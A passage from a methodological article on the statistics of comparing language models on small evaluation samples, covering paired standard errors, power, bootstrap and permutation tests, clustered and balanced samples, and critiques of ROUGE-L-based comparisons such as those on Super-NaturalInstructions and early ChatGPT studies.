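With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, s is 0.25, as in the main example. If A and B had each answered a different random set of 100 instances, r would be 0 and the interval would widen from 4.9 to 6.9 points. Each model would need 200 instances to bring it back to 4.9. If r were 0.8, 40 shared instances would also give 4.9 points.

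Pairing should reduce the standard error of the difference between two models' scores, because Miller expects the scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models. Pairing would increase the standard error only if the correlation were negative. A positive correlation is also likely with ROUGE-L because an oddly worded reference lowers both models' scores. A reader who only checks whether the models' separate error bars overlap ignores this correlation and may miss a real difference.

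*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. The standard error of the paired difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score, which is what the formula gives for r = 0.5. Wang did not test overlap metrics, so this finding is only a rough guide for ROUGE-L.

### The chance of detecting a real difference

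With 600 instances, the interval is plus or minus 2 points, which is too wide to detect a 2-point difference reliably. The interval excludes zero only if the observed gap is larger than 2 points, and when the true difference is exactly 2, that happens half the time. This probability of detecting a real difference is called power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

Miller gives a formula for the number of instances. For a true difference δ, a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, it simplifies to

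n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

The 0.84 is there because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. With s = 25 points and δ = 2 points, n is 1,225. Miller's example, with a 3-point difference and a larger s of 33 points, needs an n of 969. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions.

With only 100 instances, the power to detect a true 2-point difference is about 13%. The better model still scores higher in 79% of such tests, so the result is useful to someone who must choose between the two models. It is poor support for a published claim, because the observed gap must exceed 4.9 points to be statistically significant. Significant results therefore overstate the true difference by a factor of at least 2.4, and by a factor of three on average. In about one in 40 significant results, the worse model is ahead.

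Card, Henderson and colleagues found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that experiments with too little statistical power were common in language research. On WNLI, a reading test with 147 instances, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points to have an 80% chance of the improvement being detected as statistically significant. The average improvement claimed in papers was 1.7 points.

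For metrics without a simple formula, "With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" estimates power by simulation. The researcher assumes a true difference and a realistic spread, generates thousands of artificial test sets and runs the planned significance test on each. The power is the share of tests that come out significant in the right direction. For machine translation, the paper estimates that 2,000 sentences give about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point. It recommends calculating power before the experiment, and enlarging or retiring test sets that are too small to detect the improvements people now make.

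### Bootstrap and permutation tests

A researcher can also estimate the uncertainty by reusing the observed scores, without assuming that averages follow a normal distribution. The bootstrap produces an interval:

1. Draw n instances at random from the n in the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep A's and B's scores for each instance together.
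2. Calculate the average difference for this draw.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

In the five-instance example, drawing instances 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 puts A ahead by 24 points, while drawing 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 puts B ahead by 4.

A permutation test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were interchangeable. If they were, A's and B's scores on any instance could just as easily have been the other way round. Swapping them reverses the sign of the difference:

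1. Reverse the sign of each difference with probability one half.
2. Calculate the average.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, or go through every combination of signs if there are few instances.
4. Count the share of averages at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Five instances have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. Sixteen of them give an average gap of 10 points or more in either direction, so p is 0.5 and A's 10-point lead is no evidence that A is better. Even if A had won on all five instances, p could not have been below 2/32, or about 0.06. The software package *evalci* (2026) goes through all combinations for up to 12 instances and samples them at random for more. For BLEU, which is not an average over instances, Card and colleagues swap the two systems' outputs and recalculate the score each time.

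*Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses test sets of 150 to 198 items to compare models before and after extra training, with 20,000 bootstrap draws per comparison. As is typical with small test sets, most of the intervals include zero, and there are about as many significant results as chance alone would produce.

### When the normal approximation fails

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors can be too narrow in a small sample, because the standard deviation s is itself an estimate and the sample can miss rare, extreme scores. The problem is clearest with right-or-wrong scores. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width even though the model might get other questions wrong. The bootstrap also gives an interval of zero width, because resampling 20 correct answers can't produce a wrong one.

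Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of this kind with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or Bayesian intervals that start from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. When there are many questions, Miller considers the normal approximation sufficient and the bootstrap usually unnecessary. Bowyer and colleagues agree about tests with thousands of questions, so they and Miller disagree mostly about tests with a few hundred or fewer.

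ROUGE-L scores are fractions, and for these the problem is smaller. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with 15 to 100 instances, and also drew small samples from real results that included ROUGE-L scores for news summaries. The comparison included the t interval, which replaces 1.96 with a larger number for small samples (2.14 for 15 instances and 1.98 for 100). In the simulations with fractional scores, 95% intervals contained the true value this often:

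| | 15 instances | 100 instances |
|---|---|---|
| One model's average, bootstrap | 86.2% | 94.0% |
| One model's average, t interval | 87.9% | 94.0% |
| Paired difference, bootstrap | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Paired difference, t interval | 94.9% | 95.0% |

The t interval works well for paired differences, probably because much of the skew in the two models' scores cancels out. The percentages are averages over many kinds of data, and in the worst case the interval contained the true value only 86.7% of the time. In the main example, using the t interval widens the margin from plus or minus 4.9 points to 5.0, so the normal approximation is not the main problem with 100 paired ROUGE-L scores.

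Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 instances and recommends a variant of the t interval that stays within the limits of the scale. For p-values on fractional scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size. The permutation test and the paired t-test also had false-alarm rates close to 5%. These two tests compare system scores more directly because they use the average difference instead of ranks.

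### Several questions on one document

All the calculations so far assume independent instances. Suppose instead that the 100 instances are ten questions on each of ten documents. If one document happens to suit A's style, A will probably gain on all ten of its questions, so the researcher has learned less than from ten separate documents. With m questions per document, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

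design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the differences for two questions on the same document. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 100 questions carry as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens from 4.9 to 8.2 points. A document that is equally hard for both models does not affect a paired comparison, because it lowers both scores by the same amount.

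Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school maths problems made from templates, each with many variants. One model's score varied from sample to sample by 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The effect was much weaker for coding tasks from different software projects, where drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the variation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Miller also found that the effect differed between tests, with accounting for clusters tripling the standard error on one reading test but raising it by only 10% on another.

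The remedy is to treat the document as the unit. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws whole documents. In a permutation test, the researcher reverses the signs of all the differences for a document together. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how models revise beliefs, does this with 2,415 items from only 221 stories. The method works poorly when there are few documents. Qiu's 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and widening the interval accordingly. A researcher who can still choose the instances should take one question from each of 100 documents.

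### Several answers to the same question

A language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same question. The variance of the differences therefore has two parts:

s² = variance between instances + variance between repeated answers

If each model answers every question K times and the researcher averages the scores, the variance due to differences between repeated answers falls to 1/K of its original size, but the variance due to the choice of questions stays the same.

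Suppose variation between repeated answers to the same question accounts for 60% of the variance in the main example. With four answers per question, the interval for 100 instances narrows from 4.9 to 3.6 points, and no number of repeats can bring it below 3.1. Using 400 different instances with one answer each would also take 400 answers per model, but would narrow the interval to 2.5 points. Repeating questions is therefore most useful when no more instances are available. Treating the 400 repeated answers as independent instances would make the interval look narrower than it is.

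In Wang's data, most of the random error usually came from variation between repeated answers to the same problem. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if their scores are not paired by problem, and by 8 if they are. Pairing the scores and averaging many answers per problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. These are again right-or-wrong scores, and the share of error from repeated answers may be different for ROUGE-L.

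Miller advises against removing the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, because this changes the behaviour under test and can move the variation from the answers to the instances, where averaging cannot reduce it. Wang saw such a shift on a test of code reasoning, where the total noise was about the same at a low and a high temperature.

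### Picking the best of many models

The more models a researcher compares on one small sample, the more likely it is that the winner was lucky. Suppose ten equally good models answer the same 100 instances, and their instance scores have σ = 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two models. The highest of the ten system scores will be, on average, about 2.7 points above that model's true average. An ordinary confidence interval for the winner doesn't correct for this because it is valid only if the researcher chose the model before seeing the scores.

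*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this excess for the top positions on 14 leaderboards and found between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks and 173 entries, the two leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high, while the typical new record in 2025 improved on the previous one by only 0.8 points. The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of instances, so halving it takes four times as many instances.

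A simple protection is to choose the winner on one random half of the instances and report its score on the other half. The same applies to choosing between prompts or settings for a single model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for this case that repeats the split many times.

Significance tests can also mislead when many models are compared. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, a 5% false alarm rate would still produce about two "significant" differences on average. For 30 or more instances, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf correction, which uses resampling to estimate how large the largest of the 45 gaps tends to be by chance.

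### More instances do not correct the metric

All these methods start from the ROUGE-L scores, so they leave model error untouched. Suppose A's answers are really better by 1 point, but B's brevity earns it 3 extra points, so that its true ROUGE-L lead is 2 points. With s = 0.25, the 95% interval behaves as follows:

| Instances | Width of interval (points) | Contains the true ROUGE-L gap | Contains the true quality gap |
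|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.9 | 95% | 78% |
| 600 | ±2.0 | 95% | 16% |
| 1,225 | ±1.4 | 95% | 1% |
| 10,000 | ±0.5 | 95% | 0% |

With 100 instances, the interval usually includes the correct answer, but only because it is so wide. With 1,225 instances, the researcher has an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result that favours B, the worse model.

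## What a balanced sample measures

A larger sample makes an average more precise, but it does not change which average the sample estimates. Suppose a test set has 9,000 short-answer instances and 1,000 open-ended ones, and two models have these average ROUGE-L scores:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short-answer instances | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Open-ended instances | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Full set | 0.650 | 0.624 |
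| Balanced sample | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Nine in ten instances in the full set are short-answer, so A's full-set score is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.650, and B's is 0.624. In a balanced sample, half the instances come from each group, so A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.48. A leads by 2.6 points on the full set but trails by 3 on the balanced sample.

This reversal is not due to chance, because the table shows each group's true average. A larger balanced sample would only make B's lead more certain.

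Both averages have the same form:

system score = w₁ × m₁ + w₂ × m₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the group averages, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that add up to 1. A is 4 points better on short answers and 10 points worse on open-ended ones, so it leads whenever short answers have a weight above 10/14, or about 71%. The order can reverse only because each model is better in one group. If A were better in both, it would lead under any weights.

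Researchers often use balanced subsets to save money. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) draws 25 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, so each subject counts for a fourteenth of the score regardless of its size. For MuSiQue, a test in which the model must combine several facts, the same study draws 300 questions without balancing them, which gives 163 two-step, 84 three-step and 53 four-step questions. The MMLU-Pro score is therefore an equal-weight average of the subject scores, while the MuSiQue score estimates the average over all the answerable questions.

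### Recovering the full-set score

A researcher who knows the group sizes can estimate the full-set score from a balanced sample by averaging the scores within each group and weighting those averages by the groups' shares of the full set. For A, this gives 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.650 again. The method requires a random sample from every group. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* uses two of the three kinds of puzzle in a test called MuSR and leaves out the murder mysteries, so reweighting cannot recover a model's score on those.

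Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the sample has 100 instances from each group, and the scores in both groups have standard deviation s. The variance of the reweighted average is

0.9² × s²/100 + 0.1² × s²/100 = 0.0082 × s²

The mean score of n instances drawn in the right proportions has a variance of s²/n, which equals 0.0082 × s² when n is about 122. The 200 balanced instances therefore give an estimate about as precise as 122 proportional ones would. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the short answers, which have 90% of the weight but make up only half of the sample. With s = 25 points, as in the earlier examples, the 95% interval is plus or minus 4.4 points, compared with 3.5 for 200 proportional instances.

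For G groups with shares W of the full set and equal numbers in the sample, the general formula is

effective sample size = n / (G × sum of W²)

If the groups are equally large in the full set, the formula gives n, so reweighting does not reduce the effective sample size. The reduction is largest when one group makes up almost the whole test set. With two groups, the effective sample size is then about half of n.

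### When equal weights are the better choice

The mix of questions in the full set may not reflect how people use the models. A test set may have 9,000 short-answer questions just because they are easy to collect and check. Someone whose users mostly ask open-ended questions should prefer B, although A has the higher full-set score.

Balanced samples are also better for studying small groups. A random sample of 200 instances would contain only about 20 open-ended ones. If the differences between the models also have a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval for that group would be about ±11 points. With 100 open-ended instances it is ±4.9 points, which is narrow enough to detect B's 10-point lead.

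Equal weights have a weakness, because the result depends on how the researcher defines the groups, even when the models and their answers stay the same. If the researcher splits the short answers into four subjects and leaves the open-ended questions as one group, A leads by (4 × 4 − 10) / 5, or 1.2 points. If the researcher instead splits the open-ended questions into two types, B's lead grows from 3 points to 5.3. A paper that reports the score for each group avoids this problem, because readers can apply the weights that suit their own use.

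### Balanced labels

In classification tasks, researchers often balance the labels, which are the answers the model may choose from. Suppose a model must say whether a medical note mentions a side effect. It finds 80% of the notes that do and wrongly flags 10% of the notes that don't. On two test sets of 1,000 notes, it gets these results:

| | 100 yes, 900 no | 500 yes, 500 no |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
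| Model's accuracy | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Model's recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model's precision | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Model's F1 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

A program that always answers "no" is a majority baseline, meaning that it gives the most common label every time. With 900 negative notes, it is more accurate than the model, although it never finds a side effect. Balancing the labels cuts its accuracy to 0.50, so a model can no longer get a high score by guessing the common label. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on internet-connected devices, 94.7% of the 3,090,099 test observations are attacks. Calling everything an attack would be 94.7% accurate on that test set, but only 50% accurate on the study's balanced set of 327,026 observations.

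In the set with 100 positive notes, the model makes 80 correct "yes" answers and 90 false alarms, so its precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) is 80/170, or 0.47. In the balanced set, it makes 400 correct "yes" answers and 50 false alarms, so its precision is 400/450, or 0.89. Recall does not change because it depends only on the positive notes.

F1 is the F-score of precision and recall with β = 1, so it changes too. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) writes it as a function of φ, the share of positive cases. If R is recall and q is the share of negative cases that the model wrongly flags, the formula is

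F1 = 2 / (2 + (q × (1 − φ)/φ + 1 − R) / R)

As positive cases become rarer, (1 − φ)/φ grows and F1 falls, even if the model treats each kind of case exactly as before.

Balancing the labels can also reverse a ranking. A more cautious model that finds 60% of the side effects and wrongly flags only 2% of the other notes has an accuracy of 0.94 on the unbalanced set, higher than the original model's 0.89. On the balanced set, its accuracy is 0.79, lower than the original model's 0.85. The ranking by F1 reverses in the same way.

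*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a real case in which precision fell sharply as the share of positive cases fell. One detector had a precision of 1.00 on a collection where every case was positive, 0.91 on one where 82% were, and 0.183 on one where 10.5% were. The perfect score is not evidence that the detector is good, because false alarms are impossible when every case is positive. Averaging the two higher figures would give an estimate of 0.955 for the third collection, about five times the actual precision. A calculation that accounted for the share of positive cases predicted 0.177.

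*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a formula for correcting precision measured on a balanced test set. It multiplies the number of true positives by the ratio of the real share of positive cases to their share in the test set, and the number of false positives by the same ratio for negative cases. It then recalculates precision from the adjusted counts. In the side-effect example, the 400 true positives become 400 × 0.1/0.5 = 80 and the 50 false positives become 50 × 0.9/0.5 = 90, so precision is again 80/170 = 0.47.

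The correction is unreliable when the sample is small. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that estimation errors from limited test sets are often large when one class is rare. With 100 negative notes, the model would make about ten false alarms, but anything from four to 16 would be unsurprising. If recall stayed at 0.80, the corrected precision would range from 0.69 with four false alarms to 0.36 with 16.

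Macro precision, the average of the labels' precisions, also depends on the mix of labels. In the example, it is 0.85 on the balanced set and 0.72 on the unbalanced one, whereas the average of the two labels' recalls is 0.85 on both. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) proves the general point and suggests recalculating macro precision as if all labels were equally common, which gives the same value as a large balanced sample would.

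### Samples chosen because two metrics disagree

Researchers who compare two metrics sometimes ask people which metric is right only in cases where the two disagree. This saves work, because cases where they agree cannot show which is better. However, the sample then measures how often each metric is right when they disagree, rather than how often it is right overall.

Suppose two metrics, X and Y, mark 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect, and they agree on 900. When they agree, people confirm the verdict 95% of the time. When they disagree, people side with X 80% of the time and with Y 20% of the time.

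| | All 1,000 answers | 100 agreements, 100 disagreements | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics agree with each other | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| X matches people | 93.5% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Y matches people | 87.5% | 57.5% | 20% |

The researcher set the agreement rates in the last two columns by choosing the sample, so they don't show how often the metrics agree in practice. X is better in every column, but its lead grows from 6 points to 30 and then 60. The lead equals the share of disagreements in the sample times 60 points, the difference between 80% and 20%. We can therefore use the lead to tell which metric is better, allowing for chance, but not by how much.

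Janiak and colleagues' human check of 200 answers also oversampled disagreements between ROUGE-L and the LLM judge, so it probably overstates the judge's advantage in precision. If researchers publish how many agreements and disagreements the full set contains, readers can reweight the two groups as they would short-answer and open-ended instances.

### How Super-NaturalInstructions weights its tasks

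Super-NaturalInstructions is a collection of 1,616 language tasks, each with written instructions and examples. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used the collection in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* to train a model, Tk-Instruct, and test that model on unfamiliar tasks. The S-NI scores in the distillation comparison between AED and AKL also come from this collection.

The researchers set aside 154 tasks for testing, 119 in English and 35 in other languages. They balanced the labels in the test tasks and took at most 100 instances from each, although the average task in the collection has 3,106. *Ensemble-Instruct* (2023), a later paper that uses the English tasks, reports 11,810 test instances for them, or about 99 per task. The system score is therefore nearly an equal-weight average of tasks, and a task with 6,000 instances in the collection counts no more than one with 100.

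When every task has equal weight, kinds of task that include more tasks count for more of the score. In the paper's list of 119 English tasks, 24 (20% of the score) ask whether one sentence follows from another, and one (less than 1%) asks the model to correct grammar. Of the 119 tasks, 73 belong to categories for which the list gives exact match as the metric, which means the expected answer is usually a label or a single word. *Self-Instruct*, published the same year, and *REFINE-AF* (2025) both describe the collection as skewed towards classification.

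Wang and colleagues reported these ROUGE-L scores:

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer of a random example | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 | – |
| mTk-Instruct (multilingual version) | 57.1 | 66.1 |
| Model trained on the test tasks | 74.3 | 94.0 |

The balanced labels make the column for other languages easier to interpret. Thirty of its 35 tasks ask about cause and effect, and most of those have two possible answers, so copying the answer of a random example should be right about half the time. The copying program scored 50.3. GPT-3 scored 51.3 and InstructGPT 52.8, barely better than guessing, although these scores look respectable next to their English ones.

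### Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT

On the English tasks, Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by 9.9 points even though it has 11 billion parameters and InstructGPT has 175 billion. Because OpenAI charged for each answer, the researchers scored GPT-3 and InstructGPT on only 20 random instances per task, or 2,380 in total. Chance, the mix of tasks and the metric could each have contributed to the gap.

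Chance cannot explain Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT. ROUGE-L scores lie between 0 and 100, so their standard deviation is at most 50 points, which occurs only if half the scores are 0 and half are 100. The standard error of InstructGPT's score is therefore at most 50/√2,380, or about one point. The standard error of Tk-Instruct's score is at most half a point if the score comes from all 11,810 instances. With these maximum errors, the confidence interval for the lead is 7.7 to 12.1 points. This interval applies only to these 119 tasks, and the gap could be different on others.

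The mix of tasks does not explain the lead either. Wang and colleagues found that, in every task category, Tk-Instruct did better than the other models that had not been trained on the test tasks. Weighting the categories differently would therefore change the size of the lead but not reverse it, unlike in the example with short-answer and open-ended instances.

The remaining factor is the metric, ROUGE-L, which gives a correct label a lower score when extra words surround it. Tk-Instruct was trained to give the sort of short answer that the references contain. Its training data came from 757 other tasks in the same collection, with instructions in the same format and references from many of the same kinds of source. The researchers removed training tasks that came from the same datasets as the test tasks, so the model was not trained on the test answers themselves.

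In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) measured how much the answer format matters on the same test set. They compared T0, which had been trained on other instructions, with a small Tk-Instruct trained on ten instances per task. They then repeated the classification tasks with a program that limited the models' output to valid labels.

| | Valid labels | Classification, exact match | Overall ROUGE-L |
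|---|---|---|---|
| Random valid label | 100% | 42.7 | – |
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0 | 32.3 |
| T0, valid labels only | 100% | 51.3 | 40.7 |
| Small Tk-Instruct | 96.2% | 44.3 | 45.3 |
| Small Tk-Instruct, valid labels only | 100% | 47.1 | 45.9 |

T0 went from well behind on classification to 4 points ahead. The gap in overall ROUGE-L shrank from 13.1 points to 5.2, so about 60% of the original gap came from T0's failure to use the expected labels. The rest came from the tasks that require longer answers, where Tk-Instruct led by 42.2 to 27.4. The experiment did not separate quality from style on those tasks.

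Training on a single instance per task raised the share of valid labels from 27% to 97% and exact match from 12.8% to 43%. Random guessing among the valid labels would give about the same exact match as the trained model. With up to 50 training instances per task, examples with deliberately wrong answers worked almost as well as correct ones. In both cases, the model could have learned the format without learning to do the task.

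Using the right label is part of following instructions, so it was fair for T0 to lose some points. But the original scores would mislead a reader who wants to know which model answers better when label format is ignored. Kung and Peng did not run this test on InstructGPT, so the share of its 9.9-point deficit that comes from format is unknown. Each InstructGPT prompt included two worked examples, which should have reduced the problem.

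*Self-Instruct* (2022) has a comparison closer to the one with InstructGPT. It trained one copy of GPT-3 on Super-NaturalInstructions and another on instructions that GPT-3 had written. On the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks, the copy trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 49.5 ROUGE-L, InstructGPT 40.8, and the copy trained on GPT-3's instructions 39.9. The paper attributes the advantage of models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions to the similar style and format of the training and test instructions.

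The researchers then wrote 252 new instructions for practical tasks, such as writing emails and programs, and rated the models' answers themselves. The copy trained on GPT-3's own instructions did far better than the copy trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, and its share of acceptable answers was within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT's. The copy trained on Super-NaturalInstructions had the highest ROUGE-L of the three models, but the researchers rated its answers the worst.

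This reversal fits the idea that training on similar references raises ROUGE-L scores, but the tasks changed along with the metric. Training on classification may instead prepare a model poorly for writing emails. To separate the two explanations, people would have to rate the same answers that ROUGE-L scored.

The size of the lead also depends on the prompt. In *Self-Instruct*, the prompts included a description of each task but no worked examples. Tk-Instruct scored 46.0 and InstructGPT 40.8, so the lead was 5.2 points instead of 9.9.

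### What the reported correlations support

Wang and colleagues collected human ratings for ten instances from each of 60 randomly chosen English tasks. A crowd worker saw the model's answer next to the reference, and the model got credit if the worker liked its answer at least as much as the reference. Tk-Instruct got credit for 77% of its answers. With 600 instances, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 3.4 points, or somewhat wider if answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

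The Pearson correlation between these ratings and ROUGE-L across several methods was 0.998. Later papers have relied on this figure. *Tuna* (2023), for example, cites it to explain why it uses ROUGE-L for all 119 tasks.

High correlations are easy to get when the systems' scores are widely spaced. Wang and colleagues' English ROUGE-L scores for T5-LM, T0, GPT-3, InstructGPT and Tk-Instruct are 30.2, 32.3, 45.0, 52.1 and 62.0. Suppose human scores for these five models were the same, but with those of T5-LM and T0 swapped. The correlation would still be 0.994, even though ROUGE-L would put those two models in the wrong order. *Ensemble-Instruct* compares models that score 48.2 and 50.4 on the same test set, about the same gap as between T5-LM and T0.

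The correlation is better evidence against a very large bias. Suppose people agreed with ROUGE-L on all five models, except that ROUGE-L gave Tk-Instruct extra points for its style. With 3 extra points, the correlation would be 0.997, almost the reported 0.998. With 10, enough to account for the whole lead over InstructGPT, it would be 0.958. A correlation of 0.998 over models like these would therefore make it unlikely that the bias explains the whole lead, but a bias of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

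The correlation is also an average over all kinds of task. When the reference is a label, a correct answer ties with it and a wrong answer loses, so human credit, accuracy and ROUGE-L all measure nearly the same thing. About 61% of the English tasks are of this kind, so ROUGE-L could do poorly on the rest and still have a high correlation overall.

The same reasoning applies to the paper's other correlation, 0.970 between ROUGE-L and accuracy on types of task that researchers usually treat as classification. When the answer and the reference are each one word, ROUGE-L is 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't, just as accuracy is. The correlation is below 1 partly because these types include some tasks with longer answers. This correlation is a good reason to use one metric for a mixed test set, but it is not evidence about open-ended answers.

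Wang and colleagues are more careful than some of the researchers who cite them. They call ROUGE-L a good proxy for overall performance but warn that it may fail on some tasks, such as rewriting and error correction, where copying the input can score well. Those two categories make up 12 of the 119 English tasks. They also acknowledge that the collection is skewed towards short answers and English, and that InstructGPT's unpublished training data may overlap with the test tasks.

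*Self-Instruct* says that automatic metrics cannot measure performance on many of its 252 practical instructions. *Ensemble-Instruct* nevertheless uses ROUGE-L to score models on them. The 0.998 does not support this use, because it comes from other tasks with mostly shorter answers.

### A subset score beside a published full-set score

In the example with short-answer and open-ended instances, suppose a researcher runs B on a balanced sample and takes A's full-set score from an earlier paper. B gets 0.48 and A has 0.65, so A seems to lead by 17 points. If the researcher instead runs A on the balanced sample and looks up B's full-set score, B seems to lead by 17 points. A's own scores on the full set and the balanced sample differ by 20 points.

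A random sample does not cause this problem. Its average is an unbiased estimate of the full-set score, so comparing it with a published score is fair apart from random sampling error. Unequal samples did little harm in Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers tested InstructGPT on only a fifth of the test instances, but they drew the same number from every task, so each task kept almost the same weight.

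Early evaluations of ChatGPT were often less careful. Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, tested it before OpenAI offered programmers access, so they had to use the chat website. They scored ChatGPT on 30 to 200 instances per task and put the results in a table next to other models' published scores, which they describe in the caption as coming from full test sets. These are three of the comparisons, with 95% Wilson intervals added:

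| Test | ChatGPT | Interval | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (science questions) | 93.3% (28 of 30) | 79–98% | 86.5% |
| COVID-19, scientific claims | 92.0% (46 of 50) | 81–97% | 74.7% |
| COVID-19, social claims | 73.3% (22 of 30) | 56–86% | 77.7% |

If the samples were random, the lead on scientific claims is too large to be chance, but the lead on EntailmentBank could be. Bang and colleagues say they prioritised diversity in their samples. If this gave rare kinds of questions more weight than they have in the full sets, the intervals don't account for the resulting error.

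A further problem with the score for social claims is that it excludes 20 of the 50 sampled claims because ChatGPT refused to verify them. If refusals had counted as wrong, ChatGPT's accuracy would have been 44%, below the 50% in the paper's table for an older model without special training. Refusals are arguably different from errors, but the published score measures accuracy only on the claims that ChatGPT judged.

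The table also compares ChatGPT with an earlier GPT model on news summaries, and ChatGPT's ROUGE-1 is slightly higher, at 35.29 against 35.27. ChatGPT's score comes from 50 articles. The earlier model's score comes from Goyal and colleagues, who used samples of 500 articles, so neither score covers the full test set. A gap of 0.02 points between different sets of articles is no evidence that one model is better.

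One comparison of dialogue models had both an unmatched sample and a poor metric. ChatGPT had a ROUGE-L of 18.6 on 50 conversations, compared with a published 40.0 for a specialised model, although human judges rated ChatGPT's replies as high quality. Bang and colleagues suspect that the replies scored badly because they were longer than the references and contained extra knowledge. Running both models on the same conversations would have made the comparison fairer, but ROUGE-L would still have penalised the longer replies.

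*A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets* (Laskar, Bari and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger study, covering 255,000 answers from 140 tasks. ChatGPT again had lower ROUGE scores than the best specialised summarisation models, but the annotators preferred its summaries.

Bang and colleagues' approach was common. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Of these, 42% compared models on different samples (54 of the 142 preprints and 34 of the 70 peer-reviewed papers). Typically, researchers ran ChatGPT on a random sample and other models on the whole test set. Many used only 10 to 50 examples for ChatGPT. With ten right-or-wrong questions, a model that gets eight right is not significantly better than one that scores 50% on the full set (p = 0.11). Papers also tended to state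 the size of the full test set prominently and put the real sample size in a footnote or an appendix.

Researchers usually use such samples to reduce the number of model runs. *MINT* (2023), a test in which models solve problems over several turns, gives the example of HotpotQA, which has 7,405 test questions. At five turns per question, the full set would require about 37,000 model runs. Earlier studies had each drawn their own random sample, which made their results harder to compare. *MINT* provides one small shared set, but it selects questions that need several steps, so scores on it don't estimate full-set scores either.

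A small balanced sample can still allow a fair comparison between models. Ecosyste.ms' *ChatGPT vs. BERT* describes a comparison of ChatGPT with four BERT-style models, an older kind of language model, on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The researchers drew 25 instances per label for nearly every task and published all the models' predictions on them. Because every model was tested on the same instances, a reader can compare their scores with each other, but not with published GLUE scores.

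Balloccu and colleagues recommend running every model on the same sample and publishing that sample, instead of copying scores from earlier papers. If an earlier paper's model answers are public, the researcher can select the answers to the sampled instances and rescore them with the same software, without running the model again.

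## How far a small-sample ranking carries over

Even when every model answers the same small sample, the ranking is useful only if it also holds beyond those instances. Suppose a researcher ranks ten models on 100 instances from a test set of 10,000. The researcher may hope that the ranking also holds for:

- the full test set, including the 9,900 instances that nobody ran
- a fresh sample of the same tasks, such as next year's version of the test
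- new models, unlike the ones whose results guided the choice of the 100 instances
- other tasks, such as writing emails instead of answering exam questions

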